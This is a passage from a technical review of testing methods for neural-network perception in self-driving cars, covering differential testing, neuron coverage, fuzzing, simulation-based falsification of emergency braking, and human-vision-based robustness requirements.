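If all the networks make the same mistake, they agree and DeepXplore does not detect it. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely in practice, because different teams usually build and train their networks independently. This argument is weak because separate teams often use the same public data. The three steering networks in their own experiment had similar designs and were trained on the same recordings. One accident that motivated the work was a Tesla crash in which the car failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. If the shared recordings contain no such trailer,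 all the networks may fail to recognise one.

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, provide some evidence on whether networks share errors. They used an image generator to change features such as the shape, position and texture of objects until EfficientNet-B4, then one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, gave a wrong label. They then tested two other networks, trained to resist small pixel changes, on these images. The two networks classified only 27% and 24% of them correctly, compared with 56% and 53% of images with small pixel changes made to fool EfficientNet-B4.

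These figures overstate the problem for differential testing. Two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, if they give different wrong labels. In earlier experiments, human viewers also judged that only about 80% of such generated images kept the intended label, and the two comparison networks may already have been less accurate. Even so, networks share errors often enough that agreement is poor evidence of a right answer.

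A small number of disagreements is also hard to interpret, because similar networks can make the same mistakes. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical LeNet-1 networks. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it took 616 steps, and when they differed by one image, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

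Disagreement can also signal an error where there is none, or point to the wrong network. The seeds have no labels, so the method would not detect the error if all three networks output "stopped car" for a picture of an empty road. If darkening the picture then makes C output "clear road", only C is right. A majority vote would label the picture "stopped car", and retraining on that label would train C to make the same error as the others.

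Some ImageNet classes overlap, such as "screen" and "monitor" or "coffee mug" and "cup", so two networks that differ on such a pair may both be giving reasonable answers. Steering networks output an angle, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Like all image generators, DeepXplore can also produce invalid pictures, such as one so dark that no answer is right. A person therefore still has to look at each picture before treating a disagreement as evidence of an error, but looking at 2,000 selected pictures is much less work than labelling a million.

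### Neuron coverage

DeepXplore's second goal, activating unused neurons, had more influence on later research than the comparison of networks. Pei and colleagues proposed it as a general measure of how thoroughly a set of test images T exercises a network with the neurons N:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with output above t for at least one image in T) / |N|

The measure is modeled on statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. If a statement never runs, the tests can't reveal a bug in it. Statement coverage is useless for neural networks because every image passes through the same code. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for all 15 networks but activated at most 33.1% of the neurons, with the activation threshold t set to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

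Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe a six-neuron network in which one input covers 67% of the neurons at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and report that they still found new errors after coverage was complete.

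Researchers disagree on what counts as a neuron. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in DAVE-2, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. The likely reason is that the network applies each filter at many positions in the image, and one can count the filter once or once for every position.

Pei and colleagues offered two arguments that coverage is useful. In LeNet-5, two digits of the same class shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two digits of different classes shared 46, so activating new neurons is somewhat related to showing the network new kinds of image. They also found that including the neuron term in the digit search reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14% but increased "diversity" by 7 to 30%.

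The diversity result is much weaker than it looks, because Pei and colleagues measured diversity as the average L1 distance between a generated image and its seed. This measures how much the search changed the images, not how much they differ from each other. Since the search could only change the lighting, a larger distance means a larger change in brightness.

### Whether coverage goes with finding errors

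Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, were among the first to question whether higher coverage helps find errors. Coverage criteria divide the possible neuron activations into many small cells, and a test set scores higher the more cells it reaches. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial images, which are altered to cause an error, throughout these cells, while natural images occupied very few of them. Reaching a new cell therefore doesn't bring a search closer to an error. They concluded that the errors found in earlier work probably came from searching for errors, not from high coverage.

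Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They took two standard gradient attacks and added a term that evens out the activations within a layer, so that more neurons exceed the threshold. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, which classified digits or small photographs or steered a car. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three desirable properties:

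| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The images cause errors | 2 | 33 |
| The images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| The outputs are spread evenly over the labels | 3 | 21 |

If coverage were a good guide to test quality, most of the 64 results in each row should be in the first column.

The design is limited because the attack and the coverage term compete for the same small change to the image, so more of one can easily mean less of the other. This is a good reason not to use coverage as the goal of a search, and Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude the same. They write that they do not consider coverage useless, and that they showed a lack of correlation, not of causation. Coverage might still be useful for comparing existing test sets.

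*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) addresses that hope with a stricter measure, sign-sign coverage. In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues had based a family of such measures on MC/DC, a demanding criterion that aviation engineers use for critical software. Roughly, sign-sign coverage requires tests to show that switching one neuron on or off, with the rest of its layer unchanged, switches a neuron in the next layer. The 2020 study assembled 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a VGG-16 network. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images, which are designed to cause errors, was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them.

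Defenders of coverage can reasonably reply that a thousand failure images may have a single cause. Pei and colleagues had already warned that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of test quality. A test set with ten different errors would be more useful than one with a thousand variations of the same error. To check whether coverage helps find different errors, researchers would need to sort failure images by cause, and there is no accepted way to do that. The evidence so far is discouraging, though. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compared several criteria and found many of them insensitive to both the functional diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal defects.

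### Coverage-guided fuzzing in 2026

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer for image classifiers keeps a queue of correctly classified images. It takes an image from the queue, alters it (for example, by adding fog, blurring it or changing the contrast), and runs the network on the altered image. If the label changes, the fuzzer stores the altered image as a failure image. If the label stays the same but coverage rises, it adds the altered image to the queue for further changes. Otherwise, it discards the image. The fuzzer again takes the correct label from the original image, so it needs only one network.

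Fuzzer developers have responded to the criticism mainly by looking for better criteria. Neural Coverage (NLC), a prominent proposal from 2023, takes account of how the activations in a whole layer vary together. But *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) points out that NLC's value can fall when a tester adds images and can depend on the order of the images, neither of which should happen with a measure of coverage.

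In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared 84 fuzzing set-ups. They tested every combination of seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing the next image from the queue on four data sets: MNIST, house numbers, German traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that others have questioned criteria based on single neurons, and recommend measures that use only the numbers in the network's last layer. One of these, latent space class dispersion, measures how far an image lies from the average training image of its class.

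The main advantage of the newer measures is speed. A run guided by class dispersion took about two hours on average, compared with over 18 hours for neuron coverage. A finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range into 1,500 sections and counts the sections reached, took more than two days. The failure images hardly depended on which measure guided the search. Guiding a search by neuron coverage is apparently not the best way to increase that coverage. On all four data sets, the images from those runs activated fewer neurons than the images from runs guided by class dispersion. On the traffic signs, for example, they activated 81.8% of neurons, compared with 85.6% for class dispersion.

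Vekariya and colleagues argue that the practical benefit comes from retraining. The original networks classified only 2.8% of the failure images correctly, because the fuzzer had selected images that they got wrong. After retraining on the images from one criterion, the networks classified 80.4% of the images from other criteria correctly, and accuracy on the ordinary test sets changed by only a few percentage points. But all the criteria used the same kinds of alteration, so the improvement shows that a network can learn to cope with artificial fog and blur but doesn't establish how it would do in real fog.

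The choice of starting images, or seeds, mattered more than the criterion. TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer, favours recently altered images. This method produced failure images from only 7% of the available seeds. Limiting how often the fuzzer may alter each seed and its descendants raised this to 78%. On CIFAR-100, retraining with the wider selection improved accuracy on failure images by 84 percentage points. Retraining with the TensorFuzz selection improved it by 24 points and also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 43 points.

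These results support the critics. If seven different criteria lead to similar errors and similar retraining gains, the criterion is probably not what makes fuzzing work. The study doesn't settle this, because all 84 set-ups used some coverage criterion. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared the fuzzer DeepHunter with methods that don't use coverage, and found that gradient attacks uncovered more defects.

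### Coverage in a safety argument

A safety case for the emergency brake might include the statement that the tests activated 98% of the classifier's neurons. A reviewer would first need to know the threshold and how neurons were counted. Even then, the figure gives no error rate, and the studies above give no reason to consider a network with 98% coverage safer than one with 80%.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains why a better coverage formula would not solve this problem. High coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training, and a test set may achieve that only because it shares the training set's gaps. If neither set contains a white lorry in front of a low sun, the network may have no neuron that responds to one, and coverage can reach 100% without such an image.

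Low coverage is more informative because it can reveal gaps in the test set. Suppose 5% of the neurons respond to some training images but to none of the test images. Engineers can look up the training images that activate those neurons, and may find that most show motorcycles at night. They can then add similar images to the test set. A coverage figure could therefore support a narrow claim in the safety case, for example that the test set has no obvious gaps compared with the training set.

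Comparing the test set with the road requires a measure that does not depend on the network. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testing gives more assurance when engineers combine this type of measure with measures that do depend on it. For the emergency brake, engineers could list the vehicle types, weather and light conditions in its operational design domain and count how many combinations the test set contains. They would then see that the test set has no images of white lorries in low sun, whatever its neuron coverage.

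## An emergency braking model that shows which misclassifications cause collisions

Sanjit Seshia and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, connected an image classifier to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, then searched for wrong labels that lead to a collision. Gradient search, DLV and DeepXplore test a network on its own, so they can't show whether a wrong label would make a car crash.

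### A requirement for the whole car

Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise requirement. A requirement for recognising people may be impossible to write, so Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) propose in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* to write one for the whole system instead. For example, a self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement involves only positions and speeds, not images or labels.

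In the lecture *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) applied the same thinking to the street sign image that DLV had altered so that the network labelled it "bird house". He asked whether such a change can occur in practice and how it would affect the system that contains the network. He also asked about changes that alter many pixels but leave the scene equivalent, which a search limited to images close to the original misses.

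Even with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, a program that searches for misclassified pictures needs labels showing which pictures contain a car. In the Berkeley experiments, the program has these labels because it drew the cars itself. A label is reliable as long as a person could still see the car, which someone should check in the darkest pictures. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that the vehicle's requirement only indicates where to search for errors and does not become a specification of the network.

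### The formula and the satisfaction margin

In the braking study, Dreossi and colleagues write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time:

G (dist(t) > 0)

Here dist(t) is the distance to the car ahead at time t, and G ("globally") means at every moment of the run, so the formula rules out a collision. The notation can also express requirements with deadlines, such as "whenever the distance falls below 20 metres, the brakes come on within half a second".

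Knowing only whether a run meets the requirement gives a search no direction. The logic therefore has a second reading, which assigns each run a satisfaction margin. Papers in this field call the margin "robustness", but it has nothing to do with local robustness. A few rules determine it:

- A comparison such as dist > 5 has the margin dist − 5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins.
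- "Globally" takes the smallest margin over the run.

Suppose a car has to stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle, and its distance at four successive moments is 40, 22, 9 and 3 metres. The margins are 35, 17, 4 and −2. The run's margin is the smallest of these, −2, so the run breaks the requirement. Another run that gets no closer than 6 metres has a margin of 1, so a slightly higher speed could be enough for a violation. Breach, the falsification tool in the study, adjusts the inputs to push the margin below zero.

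### Where the classifier decides the outcome

The simulated car has a radar with a range of 30 metres. Beyond that, it relies on a camera and an image classifier. When the classifier detects an obstacle, the system enters a warning mode, in which the driver should brake. If the driver does not react, the system brakes automatically, and it brakes fully once a crash is unavoidable.

The car ahead is stationary. The initial speed can be anything from 0 to 40 mph (64 km/h), and the initial distance anything from 0 to 60 metres. The camera could in principle supply any image of 1000 by 600 pixels, which makes a direct search hopeless. Dreossi and colleagues therefore begin without images, in a procedure they call compositional falsification:

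1. They replace the classifier with a perfect one and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. U⁺ is the set of starts without a collision.
2. They replace it with a classifier that is always wrong and repeat the simulations. U⁻ is the set of starts without a collision in this case.
3. They subtract the second set from the first. What remains, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the "region of uncertainty", where the outcome depends on the classifier.
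4. They look for misclassified pictures that match starts in this region.
5. They run the full model, with the real classifier, on those starts and pictures. If there is no collision, they can update the region and search again.

A hypothetical car illustrates what the subtraction does. It starts 50 metres from an obstacle and decelerates at 2.5 m/s² whenever it brakes. With a perfect classifier it brakes immediately, and with one that is always wrong it brakes only when the radar detects the obstacle at 30 metres.

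| Initial speed | Braking distance | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 16 m | Stops | Stops |
| 30 mph | 36 m | Stops | Collides |
| 40 mph | 64 m | Collides | Collides |

Only the 30 mph start is in the region of uncertainty. At 20 mph the car can avoid a crash without the camera, and at 40 mph no classifier could prevent one. To prevent the crash at 40 mph, engineers would have to change the brakes, the camera's range or the permitted speed.

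The first two steps take little computation because only speed and distance vary, but they rely on the assumption that an always-wrong classifier is the worst one. A classifier that detects the obstacle in every other frame might make the system switch back and forth between modes, and neither simulation covers that. The boundaries of the region are also approximate, because Breach estimates them from a finite number of runs.

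### Sampling the pictures

For the fourth step, the researchers took a picture of a desert road with a car on it and varied the car's position from left to right, its distance from close to the camera to far away, and the picture's brightness from dark to bright. Each variable runs from 0 to 1 in that order, so every picture corresponds to a point in a cube and can be described by three numbers instead of 1.8 million brightness values.

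They chose the points with low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads points more evenly than chance does. The discrepancy of a set of points is

D = max over all boxes B of | share of the points in B − volume of B |

If a box fills 10% of the cube but contains 16% of the points, D is at least 0.06. Random points tend to form clusters and leave gaps, which gives a higher D.

One low-discrepancy method is the Halton sequence. To get the i-th value, the program writes i in base 2, reverses the digits and puts them after the point. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in base 2, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Each new value falls into a gap between earlier ones. A second dimension uses base 3 and a third uses base 5. The other method, the lattice sequence, takes i/m as the first coordinate of point i out of m. For the other coordinates, it multiplies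 i by a fixed irrational number and keeps the fractional part.

An ordinary grid of 1,000 points has only ten levels of brightness, so it would miss an error that occurs only between two of them. In a lattice sequence, all 1,000 points have different brightness levels. There are still gaps, because a thousand points in a cube are on average about a tenth of its width apart. The published examples are consistent with the full width representing 200 metres of distance, so a tenth would be 20 metres.

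Dreossi and colleagues tested two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, AlexNet and Inception-v3, at 1,000 lattice points. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more of the pictures. AlexNet did well when the car was in one of the two lanes and worse when it was in the middle of the road. The researchers suspect that its training set contained too few cars in that position.

A simplified classifier, interpolated from the results, estimates the label for any point in the cube. It helps reveal clusters of errors and suggests further pictures to try. On 300 random test pictures, its estimate differed from the real network's label in 8.7% of cases for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. A wrong estimate can waste a simulation or hide an error, but it can't produce a false collision if the final run uses the real network.

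The procedure requires pictures that match the region of uncertainty, but these 1,000 points covered the whole cube. On the 200-metre scale, only about 150 of them showed a car 30 to 60 metres away, where the camera could affect the outcome.

### Harmful and harmless errors

AlexNet tended to miss a car in the middle of the road in a dark picture. The researchers combined such pictures with starts in the region of uncertainty and ran the full model:

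| Initial speed | Initial distance | Picture | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Misclassified | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Misclassified | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Misclassified | −24.38 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Misclassified | 9.93 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Misclassified | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Misclassified | 7.67 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Car moved to the right, correct label | 9.09 |
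| 31 mph | 56 m | Car moved to the left, correct label | 12.41 |

The first three runs end in a collision. The last two runs are the best evidence that the wrong label caused the collisions, because they use the same speeds and distances as the second and third runs and differ only in the car's lateral position. That change is enough for the classifier to recognise the car and for the braking system to avoid hitting it.

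The errors in the three middle rows were harmless. These starting points are in the region of uncertainty, so an always-wrong classifier would have caused a collision from them. The real classifier may have missed the car at first but recognised it in time to avoid a collision. All six misclassified pictures would count equally in an error rate.

The formula for the margin contains only distance, so a margin of −24.60 presumably means that the simulated car travelled 24.6 metres past the obstacle. The margin doesn't measure how bad a crash is, because the impact speed would matter more to the people in the car.

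Inception-v3 misclassified one picture but correctly classified the pictures at nearby points in the cube. The car in the misclassified picture was 4.88 metres away, well within radar range, so the braking system did not use the camera. The simulated car collided at every initial speed from 4 to 40 mph, as it would have with a perfect classifier.

This also means that the image alone does not determine whether an error is harmless. In his lecture, Seshia showed Inception-v3 misclassifying a distant car, which was "not of concern", and a nearby car, which he called "a real hazard". The nearby car appears to be the one at 4.88 metres. If so, the error would be a hazard for a braking system that relies on its camera at short range, but not for the one in the study.

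The simulated braking may also be unrealistic. To stop from 25 mph within the radar's 30 metres, a car has to slow down by about 2.1 m/s², and ordinary cars can manage more than three times that on a dry road. At 4 mph, a brisk walking pace, an ordinary car needs well under a metre to stop once the brakes are on, yet the simulated car could not stop in 4.88 metres. The model evidently brakes very late or very gently. The experiment shows that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones, but a car with better brakes would have a different region of uncertainty.

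### Searching scenes instead of pixels

Moving a car half a lane to the side changes thousands of pixel values, many of them by a lot. The new image is therefore far outside the small regions that the Oxford methods search, even though the scene is ordinary. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020) call for more searches of this kind, which vary the scene and check the effect on the whole system. They still consider arbitrary pixel changes relevant to security, but add that a network does not need to withstand those that never make the system fail, which saves developers effort. That saving is justified only if the search has not missed harmful cases, and sampling can't guarantee that.

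In a second case study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator built by the online school Udacity. The car follows a fixed route and has to brake for a cow. A small eight-layer network labels each camera image "cow" or "not cow". The researchers trained it on 800 images from the simulator, and it correctly classified 95% of another 200.

The researchers varied the cow's lateral position by up to 4 metres either way, its orientation and the amount of red in its colour. The samples contained a cluster of errors and an isolated one. This time the researchers ran the simulator directly with the misclassified cows instead of subtracting regions, and in most cases the car hit the cow. This set-up is more realistic than the first in one respect, because the network receives a new image as the car approaches and so has several chances to detect the cow.

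Seshia, Jha and Dreossi then added failure images to the training set. The retrained networks classified about 92% of the validation images correctly. The car still hit the cows in the difficult positions, but at a lower speed because it detected them earlier. A safety engineer could count these collisions as less severe, even though every run still broke the requirement.

They also tried a different loss function, which ignores a wrong label unless the network is confident in it. An earlier paper with the same title, by Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), gives the results. With one setting, accuracy on the failure images rose from 11% to 89%, while accuracy on the original test images fell from 69% to 50%. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they probably don't show a real improvement. With two labels, guessing gets about 50% right if both are equally common. The average loss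 was about 0.7 on both sets of images, almost exactly the loss of a network that gives each label a probability of one half. Such a network can do well on the failure images by slightly favouring the label that the old network should have given.

### Limits of the braking study

The pictures have to be matched to distances in the simulation, and in the first case study the researchers did this by hand. If the matching is wrong, the classifier may be tested, for example, on a picture of a car that looks 60 metres away when the simulated car is 40 metres away. A driving simulator avoids this problem by computing the image and the distance from the same scene, as in the cow experiment.

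All the pictures in the first case study show a car inserted into the same desert road, so a network may react to traces of the insertion that would not occur on a real road. AlexNet (2012) and Inception-v3 (2015) were trained to classify general photographs, not to drive, so their particular errors don't show how the perception systems in current cars fail. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles combine several sensors and that the analysis would have to scale up substantially.

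A car that never moves satisfies the "no collision" requirement, and so does one that brakes hard at every shadow. The search therefore does not detect false positives. Engineers would need at least one more requirement, for example that the car does not brake hard on a clear road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark that builds partly on the Berkeley group's tools, has specifications with several objectives.

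Falsification cannot prove that the car is safe. According to Dreossi and colleagues, a proof would require a verifier to prove the results for the perfect and always-wrong classifiers instead of sampling them, and then to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Covering that region would mean establishing what the real network outputs for every relevant image.

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid this by replacing the network with a simpler description of its errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath verify the system with either a probabilistic or a worst-case description in place of the network. Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, address the added difficulty that environmental conditions change and are hard to quantify. *ScenicProver* (2025) is a framework for probabilistic verification of systems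 with learned components. Probabilistic proofs of this kind are reliable only if the error probabilities they use are accurate.

### When small errors add up

In the braking study, some clear misclassifications are harmless. Conversely, a network that looks accurate on every image can still cause an accident. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. In offline testing, a network processes recorded images, and its outputs don't affect the next image. In online testing, it works in a closed loop, so a wrong steering command changes the car's position and therefore what the camera records next.

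The researchers tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks that compute a steering angle from camera images. They used 90 scenarios from the commercial driving simulator PreScan, with varying roads, weather, traffic and surroundings. They chose the scenarios so that every combination of values for any two of the 32 scene attributes occurred at least once.

For each scenario, the researchers compared the results of an offline test and an online test. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. They chose the thresholds to correspond. A car pointing 2.5 degrees off course moves about a metre sideways over 22.5 metres, the distance it covers in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h.

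| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests gave different results in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. Across the three networks, the car strayed too far in 224 runs, and the offline test had not flagged a problem in 150 of them. In the two runs that passed only the online test, the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

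Small steering errors accumulate. In one scenario, the steering error of Autumn or another network was below 1 degree for every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car pointing 1 degree off course at 30 km/h drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres every second, or about 1.5 metres in ten seconds.

Ul Haq and colleagues also stress that 74 of the 76 cases with large offline errors (97%) included a lane departure, but so did 83% of all runs. The networks drove poorly. They were trained on recordings from sunny weather, and many of the scenarios included rain, snow or fog. Better networks might produce fewer disagreements, but errors can accumulate even in good networks.

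Networks can make errors on simulated images that they would not make on real ones. The researchers compared the networks on real recordings and on simulated drives with similar steering angles. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on real and simulated images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in over 95% of the comparisons. For Chauffeur, this was true in only 66%, and in the rest the error was larger on the simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's failures in the simulator may therefore not occur on a real road.

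Online tests are slow, taking up to 20 to 30 minutes per scenario, so the team looked for conditions in which engineers could rely on the offline result. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule predicted agreement correctly in only 71% of cases. It applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside. The other networks had different rules, so a manufacturer could not just adopt this one. The team's earlier study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), tested two of the networks in 50 scenarios. The offline and online results disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other, and the offline result was more optimistic every time.

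The researchers expect their findings to apply wherever a network works in a closed loop. Applying them to an emergency brake needs some care, because a steering angle can be slightly wrong, whereas a classification of "clear road" is either right or wrong. In braking, consecutive misses add up to lost time. At 30 frames per second and 100 km/h, missing a stopped car in the first 20 frames reduces the distance available for braking by more than 18 metres. An offline test that only counts errors would give the same result if the 20 misses were scattered over the approach.

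### VerifAI and tests with a real car

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a general software toolkit that the Berkeley group developed from its approach. VerifAI works with existing simulators and treats them as black boxes. The user supplies the system, a requirement and a description of the environment. The description can be a short program in Scenic, a language that defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. Such a program might place a car in a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it.

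VerifAI chooses a scene, runs the simulator and computes the satisfaction margin. Some of its search methods, such as Halton sampling, ignore the results of earlier runs. Bayesian optimisation uses them to estimate the margin across all scenes, then tries a scene where the estimate is low or very uncertain. Each failure goes into an error table with one column for every feature of the scene. The user can then look for features that the failures share.

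In one example, a car has to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car changes lanes when they are less than 15 metres away. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. This result is more useful for a hazard analysis than a pattern of altered pixels, because it describes a condition that can occur on a road and its effect on the whole car.

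Researchers later applied the toolkit to a taxiing aircraft in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) extends the use of scenario programs from simulation to recorded data. This could help engineers check whether a scene that causes a failure in simulation also occurs in real traffic.

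*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examines whether failures in simulation also happen to a real car. The team built a detailed virtual copy of part of a test track in Concord, California. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The team then selected safe and unsafe cases from the simulations and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

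Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases, so they are rough estimates for a single scenario. The 37.5% of simulated failures that did not recur took up some of the team's track time. The 6.7% of safe simulations that were unsafe on the track are more worrying, because engineers who track-test only simulated failures would miss them.

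## Human eyesight as the standard for what a classifier must recognise

In the Berkeley braking study, a darkened picture was a fair test only if a person could still see the car in it, but nobody measured how dark a picture could get before people could no longer see the car. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured such limits for eight kinds of image change and turned the results into a requirement that a program can check: if a change does not affect people's ability to recognise an object, it should not affect the classifier's either.

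As in the Oxford search methods, an altered image keeps the original's label. But the limit on change comes from an experiment with people instead of a distance that the researcher picks, so it can be much larger. A photograph of a car with artificial frost added still counts if people can see the car through it.

### Measuring the change

The engineer first chooses a task, here deciding whether a photograph shows a car, and a transformation. A transformation is a program that alters images by an adjustable amount. Hu and colleagues call a transformation safety-related if it imitates an entry in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision. They kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image can represent. Of 50 transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of changes. Hu and colleagues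 tested eight, including lower contrast, blur and frost.

A transformation's setting is a poor measure of its visual effect. The same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark picture but wash out a picture that is already bright. The researchers therefore measure the visual change Δv between an original image x and its altered version x′ with two existing image-quality formulas. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite if a viewer would not notice the difference. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A VIF of 1 means that all of it survives, and a value above 1 means that the image has improved.

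Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and 1 − VIF otherwise

In the published examples, a photograph with altered brightness has a visual change of 0.507, and an out-of-focus photograph has one of 0.985. The measure works for changes such as noise, blur and colour, but not for geometric changes such as rotation.

Such formulas can misjudge what people see. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) used VSNR alone and classed random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 as invisible in a street scene. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it presumably does, noise with a variance of 0.067 typically changes each pixel by 26% of the full range, which anyone would notice. The 2022 method is less vulnerable to this kind of error because people set the limit and the formula mainly sorts the images by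 how much they have changed.

### Two requirements

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, uses a limit t_c, the visual change up to which people recognise objects as well as in the originals:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on original images

The second, prediction-preservation, needs no correct labels. Its limit t_p is the visual change up to which people keep giving the same answers:

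share of labels kept when Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the share kept when Δv ≤ ε

Here ε is so small that only the least altered images fall below it. For the human data, the researchers set ε so that 5% of the images fell below it.

Hu and colleagues illustrate both requirements with three photographs and two altered versions of each. The network ResNet50 correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six altered images. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because it keeps its label for all three slightly altered images but for only five of the six altered images overall.

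A classifier that gets most images wrong can meet the first requirement, because its accuracy is compared with its own accuracy on the original images. A program that outputs "no car" for every image would meet both requirements, so a safety case would also need a minimum accuracy. Both requirements are averages, so a single failure image does not violate them, although it would disprove local robustness.

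### How much change people tolerate

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each image. In total, this produced 40,000 answers for altered images and another 40,000 for originals. No one saw two versions of the same photograph.

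Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". The noise pattern limits feedback processing in the brain, and the short viewing time is meant to make the comparison with a network fair. The researchers discarded answers from people who failed a qualification test or sanity checks.

The limit t_c is the visual change at which human accuracy becomes significantly lower than on the original images. To find it, they sorted the answers into intervals of visual change, smoothed the resulting curve and applied a one-sided binomial test to each interval. They found t_p in the same way, using the share of answers that did not change instead of accuracy.

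| Transformation | Limit for accuracy, t_c | Limit for same answer, t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Some of these limits are probably rough. People's accuracy held up to a contrast change of 0.77, but their answers began to change at 0.28. Those two limits should be close together if people were right about nearly all the original images.

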